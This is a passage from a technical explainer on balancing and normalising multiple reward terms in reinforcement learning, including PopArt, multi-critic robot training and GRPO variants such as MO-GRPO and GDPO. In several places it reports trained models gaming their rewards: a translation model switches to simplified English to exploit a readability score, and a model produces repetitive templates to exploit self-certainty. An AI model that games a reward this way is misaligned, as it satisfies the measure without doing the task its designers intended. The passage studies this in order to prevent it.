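If a term has no obvious maximum, an expert's performance can supply the divisor. *MORAL* learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy that imitates the expert. It then rescales each reward function:

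rescaled r_i = r_i / |J_i|

where J_i is the average discounted return of the imitation policy for expert i, measured on that expert's own reward function. After the division, each imitation policy scores 1 or −1 on its own term. The training program has already produced these policies, so the calculation costs almost nothing.

The immediate purpose is to steady the learning of the weights. The method shows someone pairs of the agent's attempts, asks which is better and updates its beliefs about the weights. It assumes that the person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

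1 / (1 + exp(−(weighted score of A − weighted score of B)))

A gap of 1 point gives a probability of 73%. If the rewards were a hundred times larger, the gap would be 100 points and the probability would be practically 100%. One surprising answer could then rule out a large share of the possible weights.

The formula's weak point is that J_i can be close to zero. If the careful courier were the expert on collisions and the reward counted collisions, the courier's return would be 0 and the rescaled reward would be undefined. The ablations in *MORAL* test how the method chooses its questions and handles noisy answers, but not what the normaliser contributes.

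### Why mixed scales are hard on a critic

So far, scale has mattered because it changes which policy scores best. It can also interfere with learning when the weights are right, because of how critics learn. A critic usually minimises a squared error,

½·(V − G)²

where V is its prediction and G is the return it should have predicted. The slope of this error with respect to V is V − G, so a larger mistake pushes the network harder.

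Suppose the courier's critic has one output for deliveries and one for collisions, and measures collisions in newtons. Its predictions start near 0. For the fast policy, the correct values are 10 for deliveries and −800 for collisions. In the layers that the two outputs share, the gradient from the collision output is therefore about 80 times as large, so the network mostly adapts to predicting collisions.

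The right weight, 0.005 per newton, solves this only if the program applies it before training the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues apply the weights afterwards, so the critic learns from rewards at their raw scales.

A critic with a single output has a similar problem if the total mixes deliveries and raw newtons. An error of 1% on collisions is then 8 points, as large as an error of 80% on deliveries. The critic's estimates can have a small relative error overall and still be almost useless for predicting deliveries.

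Even a reward that is the same for every action can slow learning. An untrained critic would first have to learn the courier's 1,000-point bonus for each hour on shift. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found a real case in the Atari game Skiing, which gives large negative rewards at every step. When its predictions started near zero, the critic could take 500 million frames of play to learn even the average return. Starting the predictions at the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames. The earlier Agent57 needed 78 billion, though it differed in other ways too.

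### PopArt

PopArt, a method from 2016, normalises what the critic learns while keeping its predictions in the original units. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets.
2. The critic's last layer produces a normalised prediction n, and the program trains it towards (G − μ)/σ.
3. The prediction in the original units is V = σ·n + μ.
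4. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the program rewrites the last layer so that V stays the same.

For a last layer with weights w and an offset b, the rewrite is

w′ = w·σ/σ′

b′ = (σ·b + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the last layer produces 0.4, so the prediction is 12. The agent then discovers a new source of reward, and both μ and σ rise to 20. Without the rewrite, the last layer would still produce 0.4 and the prediction would jump to 28, although the critic has learned nothing new about this situation. The rewrite changes the layer's output to −0.4, which keeps the prediction at 12.

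If the critic has only one output, PopArt rescales the total, so a delivery reward that is tiny compared with the force term in newtons stays just as tiny relative to it. The critic needs a separate output for each reward term, with its own mean and standard deviation. The outputs then affect the shared layers with similar strength. If the program converts the predictions back to the original units before applying the weights, the trade-offs the designer set between the terms stay the same.

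### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues propose a simpler method. At each step, the critic compares its prediction V with the reward it has just received plus the discounted prediction for the next situation, V′. The difference is the temporal-difference error,

δ = R + γ·V′ − V

and the method divides this error by a scale σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E[G²]

Here R is the reward for one step, E[G²] is the average squared return and Var(γ) is the variance of the discount factor. A constant discount factor still has variance because it counts as zero on the last step, when there are no future rewards to discount. For episodes of T steps, Var(γ) = γ²·(T − 1)/T².

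The formula estimates how large the errors are early in training, before the critic has learned much. Its derivation assumes that predictions are about as large as actual returns and that several quantities are independent, and it drops constant factors between 1 and 3. The estimate is therefore crude, but a factor of 3 hardly matters when the average loss in different Atari games ranges from below 0.01 to above 10,000.

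Dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the immediate rewards ignores the discount factor, which can change the size of returns enormously. The division can also be impossible. If a robot earns exactly 1 point a step for 100 steps, the standard deviation is 0, even though the critic has to learn returns of up to 100. For the same robot without discounting, E[G²] in the formula above is 3,383.5 and Var(γ) is 0.0099. Their product is 33.5, and its square root gives a σ of 5.8.

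Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns also fails because it ignores their order. Returns that fall smoothly from 100 to 1 would have the same standard deviation if they were shuffled, but shuffling them would produce far larger errors from one step to the next.

The method could also measure the critic's errors directly and divide by their standard deviation. Schaul and colleagues reject this because the errors shrink as the critic improves, so dividing by their standard deviation would amplify the remaining noise. In a critic with several outputs, the noise from the easiest one would disturb the others.

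The researchers tested return-based scaling on 57 Atari games, with one training run per game. With a single output, it did not meaningfully change the agent's performance. They attribute this mostly to the optimiser, Adam, which already adjusts the size of each update, and the baseline agent had presumably been tuned to cope with these games.

The method considerably improved the performance of an agent with ten outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors and two versions of the reward (limited to between −1 and 1, or not limited). Without scaling, the errors typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors, and the ten-output agent did no better than the agent with one output.

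With ten outputs, PopArt did almost as well on some measures, but its median score was far lower. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets when it reaches a million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's statistics follow recent data, so they jumped, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics from all of training, stayed stable. Those statistics could also make it slow to adapt when rewards really change.

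The ten outputs predicted versions of one game score, not separate goals such as deliveries and collisions. So the experiment supports balancing the outputs of a shared critic, but it doesn't show that doing so improves the trade-off between competing rewards.

### One critic for each group of rewards

Designers can avoid interference inside the critic by training a separate critic for each reward term or group of terms. This approach, called multi-critic learning, is now common in research on legged robots. *APEX* (2025) uses one critic for rewards that encourage a robot to move like a recorded expert and another for rewards for its task and general good behavior. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three, for walking, moving the arm and timing the footsteps. Footstep timing has its own critic because a gait repeats slowly, which makes its rewards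 less frequent than the others.

Each critic produces an advantage for its own group, and the program has to combine these into one number to update the policy. The order of operations matters here. Suppose the courier robot tries the fast and careful policies equally often. The fast policy's advantage is +2.5 on deliveries and −2 on collisions, or −400 if the robot measures collisions in newtons. The careful policy's advantages are the opposite. With equal weights, the combined advantages are:

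| How the program combines the advantages | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them, counting collisions | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adds them and then normalises, counting collisions | +1 | −1 |
| Adds them and then normalises, measuring newtons | −1 | +1 |
| Normalises each one and then adds them, in either unit | 0 | 0 |

Normalising after the addition changes the size of the update but not the balance between the terms, so the change of sensor still reverses the result. Normalising each advantage first removes the effect of the units but also changes what the weights mean. With a collision weight of 2, one collision would now count as much as 2.5 deliveries, because the deliveries have a larger spread. That rate would change whenever training changed either spread.

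Recent robot papers do this in different ways. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* normalises each group's advantage and then adds the results. *PUMA* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to do parkour. It gives its groups weights of 3 for following commands, 1.5 for placing the feet and 1 for general good behaviour, then normalises the weighted sum. Part of its foothold reward is given only when both front feet land close enough to their targets, and *PUMA* uses separate critics to handle this mix of rare and frequent rewards.

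*Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) combines three groups with the formula

A = w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + w₃·A₃

and claims that weighting advantages this way makes training less sensitive than using a single total reward. But if the critics are accurate and use the same discount factor, this sum is exactly the advantage of the weighted total reward. Any benefit must come from better predictions, because the formula leaves the exchange rates unchanged. *APEX* also says that its two critics make the reward weights less sensitive.

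*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives one critic a separate output for each reward term. If two terms would push the policy in conflicting directions, it also removes the part of the lower-priority update that opposes the higher-priority one.

There is little direct evidence for separate critics. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares one critic with two on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that has to walk and reach for things. Two critics gave a validated reach rate of 65.2%, compared with 53.8% for one. Adding five safeguards against gaming the reward did not raise the rate further (60.9%).

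However, each figure comes from a single training run. The two versions also differed in their policy updates, training curriculum, arm and finger controls and reward weights. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show which difference was responsible, and describes an experiment that would show this by changing only the critic.

### Rescaling the total reward

Several common tricks apply one scale to all the reward terms. PPO implementations often divide each reward by a running standard deviation of the returns. Many also standardise the advantages across a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Both operations come after the terms are summed, so they divide every term by the same number and don't change the terms' relative weights.

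Subtracting a mean from the rewards themselves is riskier if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. If a walking robot earns about 0.1 points a step for staying upright, subtracting 0.1 from every reward means that falling early no longer lowers its total reward.

Rescaling the total can still have a large effect on learning. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained PPO on simulated robots, with ten runs for each setting. In the Humanoid, Walker and Hopper tasks, scaling the rewards more than doubled the average score. Dividing by a suitable constant worked just as well as dividing by the running standard deviation.

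The researchers suspect that scaling helps by bringing the rewards closer in size to an untrained critic's predictions. Without scaling, the rewards far outweigh the predictions in the first advantage estimates, which are then unevenly distributed. Scaling changed this distribution most in the three tasks that benefited most from it. The researchers leave open whether a better starting point for the critic would work equally well, as it did in Skiing.

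Standardising the advantages improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Hsu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the advantages fell quickly and levelled off in some tasks but gradually rose in others. Dividing by it therefore makes the updates relatively larger or smaller as training goes on, which acts like a learning-rate schedule that nobody has chosen to suit the task.

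Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, divide advantages by a running standard deviation and then limit them to between −1 and 1. Part of the training pulls the agent towards a target policy,

target probability ∝ old probability × exp(limited advantage)

so the odds between any two actions can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, however large the rewards are.

To test this, they multiplied the advantages by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 in two Atari games, Beam Rider and Gravitar. Performance without the limit fell quickly once the factor reached 100, but the factor made almost no difference when the limit was applied. At a factor of 1,000, nearly every advantage must have been at the limit, so the target policy depended almost entirely on whether each action was better or worse than average.

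Hessel and colleagues also point out that, because of the division, normalised advantages don't shrink as the policy approaches its best. They rely on gradually lowering the learning rate to make the updates smaller.

These experiments, from 2020 and 2021, cover video games and simple simulated robots. They are good evidence that the overall scale matters to these algorithms, but the best settings for a large language model or a modern robot may be quite different.

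### Clipping the sum

Reward clipping, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1, also acts on the total, but it can change the balance between the terms. Suppose the courier's designer gives deliveries a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of 2. A step with a collision has a reward of −2, which clipping changes to −1. The fast policy then scores higher than the careful one, as it would with a collision weight of 1.

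The distortion also depends on timing. If a collision happens on the same step as a delivery, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and clipping doesn't change it. That collision reduces the reward by the full 2 points, while a collision at any other time reduces it by 1. A designer who wants to limit the rewards can avoid this by clipping each term before applying the weights.

Clipping has been common in Atari research since 2015, when DQN used it to play many games with the same settings. Schaul and colleagues object that it prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones, which makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. But in their comparison of agents with a single output, clipping gave the highest mean score. In many Atari games, a good strategy is to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, and an agent can learn this from clipped rewards.

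Limiting advantages, as Muesli does, is less drastic than clipping rewards. A limited advantage keeps its sign, so an action that is better than average on the weighted total still becomes more likely. Clipping rewards changes the total itself, so the agent learns to maximize the new total instead.

### Dividing every penalty by ten

Putting rewards on a standard scale can also make learning worse. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks trained agents to defend a simulated company network in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). An agent loses 0.1 or 1 point when an attacker takes over a computer, depending on the computer's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts a critical server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a computer to its original state, because this interrupts people's work.

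The researchers used PPO and changed only the size of the penalties during training. In their "normalised" version, they divided every penalty by 10, so the largest was −1. In another, they multiplied every penalty by 10. In a third, they multiplied the two larger penalties by 10 but left the smallest alone, which changed the ratios. They trained 15 agents for each version and attacker, and scored them all with the original penalties over 100 steps:

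| Penalties during training | Against an attacker who knows the network | Against an attacker who explores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 and 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1 and 1 (normalised) | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against the attacker who knew the network, all four versions eventually performed about equally well, but the normalised agents took significantly longer to reach that level. The agents with larger penalties did best over the first 10,000 episodes. Against the exploring attacker, the normalised agents were again the slowest, and their final score was much worse.

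Dividing every penalty by 10 keeps their ratios, so it shouldn't change which defence is best. Bates and colleagues suggest that the small, infrequent penalties gave the agents too weak a signal. The entropy bonus may also have kept the agents' choices too random, because its weight stayed at 0.01 throughout and so could have counted ten times as much relative to the normalised penalties. The experiment didn't vary that weight, so it can't separate the two explanations.

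The fourth version is harder to interpret. It made the smallest penalty a tenth as important relative to the others, which may have led the agents to neglect minor break-ins that still counted in the original score. But its scores against the exploring attacker were close to those of the normalised version at 30, 50 and 100 steps, even though the normalised version kept the ratios. Perhaps both groups of agents got stuck in a similar strategy, for reasons that aren't clear from the scores alone.

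## Normalising each reward separately in language-model training

GRPO normalises rewards only after adding them up, which is too late to correct differences in scale between them. Since 2025, researchers have tried normalising each reward separately before adding them, so that they all have the same spread.

### How GRPO works

Where other algorithms use a critic, GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents the version in TRL, an open-source training library. With several rewards, one training step works as follows:

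1. The program takes a batch of prompts, and the model writes a group of answers to each one (eight by default).
2. Each reward function scores every answer. The program multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them up, which gives each answer a total R.
3. The answer's advantage is A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. The program makes every token in the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. TRL clips the change but leaves out the KL penalty by default.

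Wang and colleagues describe adding the rewards first as a standard approach. To see its effect, suppose a model is learning to call software tools. A correctness term runs from −3 to 3, a format term is 0 or 1, and both have a weight of 1. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage if each term is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
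| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.32 | −2.03 |

With GRPO, the advantages follow the correctness scores closely, and the format term makes little difference. In the last column, both terms have the same influence. Answer B, a partly correct call in the right format, now has a higher advantage than answer A, a perfect call in the wrong format. Answer C is mostly wrong, but its advantage becomes positive.

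Separate normalisation helps when the difference in scale is accidental. A designer who deliberately gave correctness the wider scale, because a correct call matters more than a tidy one, would prefer GRPO's ranking to the one in the last column.

### How closely each term tracks the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their Theorem 1 gives this for GRPO as

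Corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ·σ_i)

where σ_i is the spread of term i, σ is the spread of the total and X_i is the sum of term i's covariances with the other terms. The proof is short. The advantage is the total minus one constant and divided by another, and neither operation affects a correlation, so the formula is just the correlation between the term and the total.

If the terms are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ. For two terms with spreads of 1 and 5, such as terms A and B earlier, the correlations are 1/√26 = 0.20 and 5/√26 = 0.98. Their squares are the variance shares of 4% and 96%. In the tool-calling example, the correlations are 0.22 for format and 0.98 for correctness.

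The same result holds for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, because that division scales every term by the same factor.

MO-GRPO, short for Multi-Objective GRPO, normalises each term within the group and then adds the results:

A = Σ (r_i − mean of r_i) / (standard deviation of r_i)

Theorem 2 gives the new correlation:

Corr(r_i, A) = (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

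Here K is the number of terms, Z_i is the sum of term i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the Z_i. If the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation is 1/√K, so the terms with spreads of 1 and 5 now both have a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Multiplying a term by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change these correlations.

According to Ichihara and colleagues, normalising each reward separately makes all the terms contribute evenly. This is always true with two terms, but with three or more it depends on the correlations between them. For the university dean's normalised scores, Theorem 2 gives 0.81 each for teaching and administration, which are correlated with each other, and 0.48 for publications.

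Two conflicting terms have equal but weak influence. If their correlation is ρ, the formula simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.32 at ρ = −0.8 and zero at ρ = −1, where the terms cancel completely.

### The bandit test

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. The test had 50 options and three reward terms, with noise of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five runs, MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which improved slowly or not at all on the two less noisy terms.

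However, all three terms measure the same underlying value of each option, which has a spread of about 1 across the options. The first and third terms are this value plus noise. The second is also the value plus noise, but with a tenth of the first term subtracted, which makes the two negatively correlated. On average, the same option is best for every term, so the agent never has to trade one goal against another. The first term dominates the sum because of its noise.

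If the agent tries every option equally often, real differences between the options account for about 9% of the variation in the plain sum. After separate normalisation, they account for about 84%. The improvement comes from giving less weight to a bad measurement when better ones are available. Using the third term alone would raise the figure to 99%.

### Translation into readable Japanese

In the translation test, Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese that is both accurate and easy to read, two goals that can conflict. The BLEURT reward estimates accuracy, and the jReadability reward estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read.

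Most scores on both measures fall between 0 and 1, but readability varies more. On the test sentences, its standard deviation was 0.13 to 0.23, depending on the model and the type of text, while BLEURT's was 0.05 to 0.09. These figures measure spread across different sentences rather than across answers to the same prompt, but readability also had the larger spread throughout the plotted training run. If its spread is three times as large and the terms are uncorrelated, Theorem 1 gives correlations of 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for accuracy.

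GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model:

| Model | Training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
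| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy for all three models. Dr. GRPO's win rates were between those of GRPO and MO-GRPO. Sarashina was almost as accurate when trained with MO-GRPO as when trained on BLEURT alone (0.70).

When trained with GRPO, the Llama model stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote a Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

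With equal weights on the raw scores, the sum is 1.56 for the English sentence and 1.09 for the Japanese one. GRPO therefore favoured the sentence with the higher sum, as a perfect algorithm would have. MO-GRPO avoids this by changing the relative weights of the two scores.

Training the Llama model to translate into Chinese, with a different readability measure, produced a similar result. Before this training, the model's output was not in Chinese 14.7% of the time. That share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

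The researchers also tried fixing the reward itself by adding a large penalty for any output that wasn't in Chinese. GRPO's rate then fell to 1.2% and MO-GRPO's to 0.6%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the GRPO model beat the untrained one 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%, and the MO-GRPO model beat it 74.0% of the time. Most of GRPO's disadvantage had therefore come from a loophole in the readability score.

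The researchers also tested whether the normalisation has to happen within each group. They calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance on an older set of translations, and used those fixed numbers throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and prevented the model from overusing the readability reward. They conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group. However, fixed numbers require an extra pass through the data and may fit badly when the type of text changes.

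The problem doesn't occur with every model. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering its accuracy. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57. But the untrained Llama-3-8B already had a readability of 0.89, almost the same as the smaller Llama model after that model had stopped writing Japanese, so Llama-3-8B may not have been writing much Japanese before training.

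A third test trained the models to follow general instructions, with one reward for quality and another for staying close to a reference length. The two conflict because the quality reward tends to favour longer answers. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, close to the untrained model's. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both goals matter. But the two normalised terms may also have mostly cancelled, as Theorem 2 predicts for strongly conflicting terms, so that training achieved very little.

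The researchers acknowledge that they relied on automatic judges, gave all terms equal weight and never tested more than two rewards on a real task.

### A second fault in GRPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, begin with a different problem, which occurs even if all the rewards have the same scale. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and each can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. The total for an answer is then 0, 1 or 2, and the advantages of the worse and better answers are:

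| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before its last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

GRPO gives the better of two answers the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. Scoring higher on both doubles the gap between the answers' total rewards, but it also doubles the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that scores higher on both rewards should have a stronger effect on the model.

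This is separate from the problem with scale. A difference in scale can change which answer in a group gets the highest advantage. Here GRPO always favours the right answer, but it gives some prompts too little weight compared with others.

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It first normalises each term within the group, as MO-GRPO does:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

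It then applies the weights and adds:

A = w₁·A₁ + ... + w_K·A_K

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts:

final advantage = (A − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The sums in each group already average zero, so the batch mean is zero too and the last step only divides.

That division stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards. The sum of four uncorrelated terms, each with a spread of 1, has a spread of 2, and the sum of nine has a spread of 3. Since the divisor is the same for every prompt, the answer that wins on both rewards keeps its larger advantage. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some training runs failed to converge.

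### Counting distinct advantages

As the table shows, leaving out GRPO's division also distinguishes the groups. Liu and colleagues object that this doesn't help much with larger groups. They count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and the count grows much faster for GDPO than for either version of GRPO as the number of answers or rewards increases.

However, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better training. One of the paper's examples also contains a mistake. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so each has a total of 1. GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the paper claims that GDPO doesn't. But the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so with equal weights each answer's scores still add up to zero.

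With more rewards, GDPO can give such answers different advantages. Suppose there are three rewards and four answers. The first answer earns only the first reward, the second earns only the second, and the other two earn only the third. Every total is 1, but with GDPO the first two answers have an advantage of 0.13 before the last step, and the other two have −0.13. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward count for more when fewer answers in the group earn it. A designer who gave all three rewards the same weight presumably considers the four answers equally good, so it isn't obvious that telling them apart helps.

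### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using four answers per prompt. As in the example above, format was 0 or 1 and correctness ran from −3 to 3. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
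| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, although the gain in format for the larger model is tiny.

The experiment combines GRPO's two faults, because the correctness scale is six times as wide as the format scale. GDPO corrects both at once, so the results don't show which one mattered. A further test of GRPO, with correctness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, could have separated their effects.

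Leaving out the division by the standard deviation had a surprisingly bad effect on format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the difference in reward scales may explain it more specifically. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are equally correct and only one has the right format. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 1.5. It gives the same advantage to the one correct answer in a group where all the formats are equal and that answer scores 3 for correctness while the rest score −3. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.75 and 4.5, so the correct format is reinforced only a sixth as strongly as the correct answer.

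GRPO's division therefore reduces the effect of the difference in scale on the format term, at least for prompts where the answers differ only in format. This would also explain why the version without the division still learned correctness well during training.

### Mathematics with a length limit

In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct final answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per prompt, and tested them on five sets of problems. The hardest was AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. The table gives the models' accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

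| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO's accuracy was higher than GRPO's for every model, by 6.3 points for the smallest. (The paper's text gives 6.7, which doesn't match its results.) But none of the models did better on AIME than before training. The smallest scored 29.8% before training and 29.4% after training with GDPO. Training made answers to these problems much shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO in the process.

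The paper says that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. This is true for length, as GDPO had fewer answers over the limit in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. GDPO was more accurate in ten of them, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. Many of the differences are under one percentage point, and the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a lead of 2.9 points on it is less than one problem.

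With the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again and its longest answers became much longer, while GDPO continued to improve.

Equal ranges don't guarantee equal spreads here, because the model soon masters the length reward. The experiment therefore isolates the second fault better than the tool-calling one does, but not completely.

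### Code with three rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs. One reward was the share of test cases passed, and another was for short answers that passed every test. With these two rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed more test cases than the model trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. About the same number of answers from each model exceeded the length limit.

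The researchers then added a reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO's advantage in passed tests disappeared, with differences of between −0.3 and +0.7 points. It did produce fewer overlong answers and fewer programs with errors:

| Benchmark | Tests passed (GRPO, GDPO) | Over the limit (GRPO, GDPO) | Programs with errors (GRPO, GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.1%, 67.8% | 11.2%, 8.5% | 20.3%, 18.8% |
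| CodeContests | 65.6%, 65.6% | 19.3%, 15.8% | 3.9%, 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 69.5%, 69.4% | 16.9%, 13.6% | 2.5%, 1.8% |
| Taco | 44.4%, 45.1% | 14.7%, 10.6% | 30.0%, 28.0% |

The paper also varies the weight of the length reward and finds that, even with GDPO, lowering the weight often doesn't have the effect a designer would expect.

### Two rewards without correct answers

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO's normalisation to two rewards with unrelated scales. They train models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers, so both rewards come from each model's own output.

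The first reward is for agreement. The model writes seven solutions to a problem, and each solution's score is the share of the seven that reach the same final answer, so it is always between 0 and 1. The second reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from a uniform guess. Its scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary.

In an ablation, the researchers normalised the sum of the two rewards instead of each reward separately, and accuracy fell. Self-certainty then contributed roughly ten times as much as agreement to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. This matters because self-certainty is easy to exploit. When it was the only reward, the model eventually wrote short, repetitive templates of about 100 tokens.

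Normalising the rewards separately, with a weight of 0.5 each, reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Normalisation can balance two rewards, but it can't make either of them a reliable sign of a correct answer. Training still broke down at around step 240 until Joarder and colleagues added a penalty on the 2% of tokens that most reduced the variety of the model's output. With that penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its best score on a set of school mathematics problems after 340 steps, whereas the scores of models trained on only one of the rewards fell to zero.

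### Outliers and correlated rewards

GDPO normalises each reward term by its mean and standard deviation, which can mislead when the scores are unevenly distributed. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that a single answer can then receive most of the training signal in its group. For example, if only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the other seven combined.

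Their method, RDPO, comes from the Chinese company Meituan and changes GDPO in two ways. The first replaces the standard normalisation. For each reward, the program:

1. sorts the answers in a group by score and measures the gaps between neighbours;
2. compresses each gap to log(1 + gap/s), where s is based on the typical range of that reward in the batch;
3. spaces the answers out according to the compressed gaps and converts their positions into scores on a normal distribution.

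If s is 1, compression reduces the ratio between a 100-point gap and a 1-point gap from 100 to 6.7. An outlier still ranks first, but it no longer dominates the group.

The second change, whitening, is meant to stop correlated rewards from counting twice. It multiplies the normalised scores by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, which makes the scores uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. RDPO then adds them up and normalises the sum across the batch, as GDPO does.

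With only two rewards, whitening does less than this description suggests. If both have a spread of 1, a correlation of ρ and equal weights, the whitened sum is

(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

This is the ordinary GDPO sum divided by a constant, so the balance between the two rewards stays the same. Three of the four tasks that Bai and colleagues used had two rewards, so for those tasks whitening mainly changes how much each task counts relative to the others in the batch.

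To compare methods, Bai and colleagues multiply two scores. The first measures how close a method comes to weighting the normalised rewards equally. Adding raw rewards is equivalent to weighting the normalised ones by their spreads, so with spreads of 1 and 5 GRPO scores

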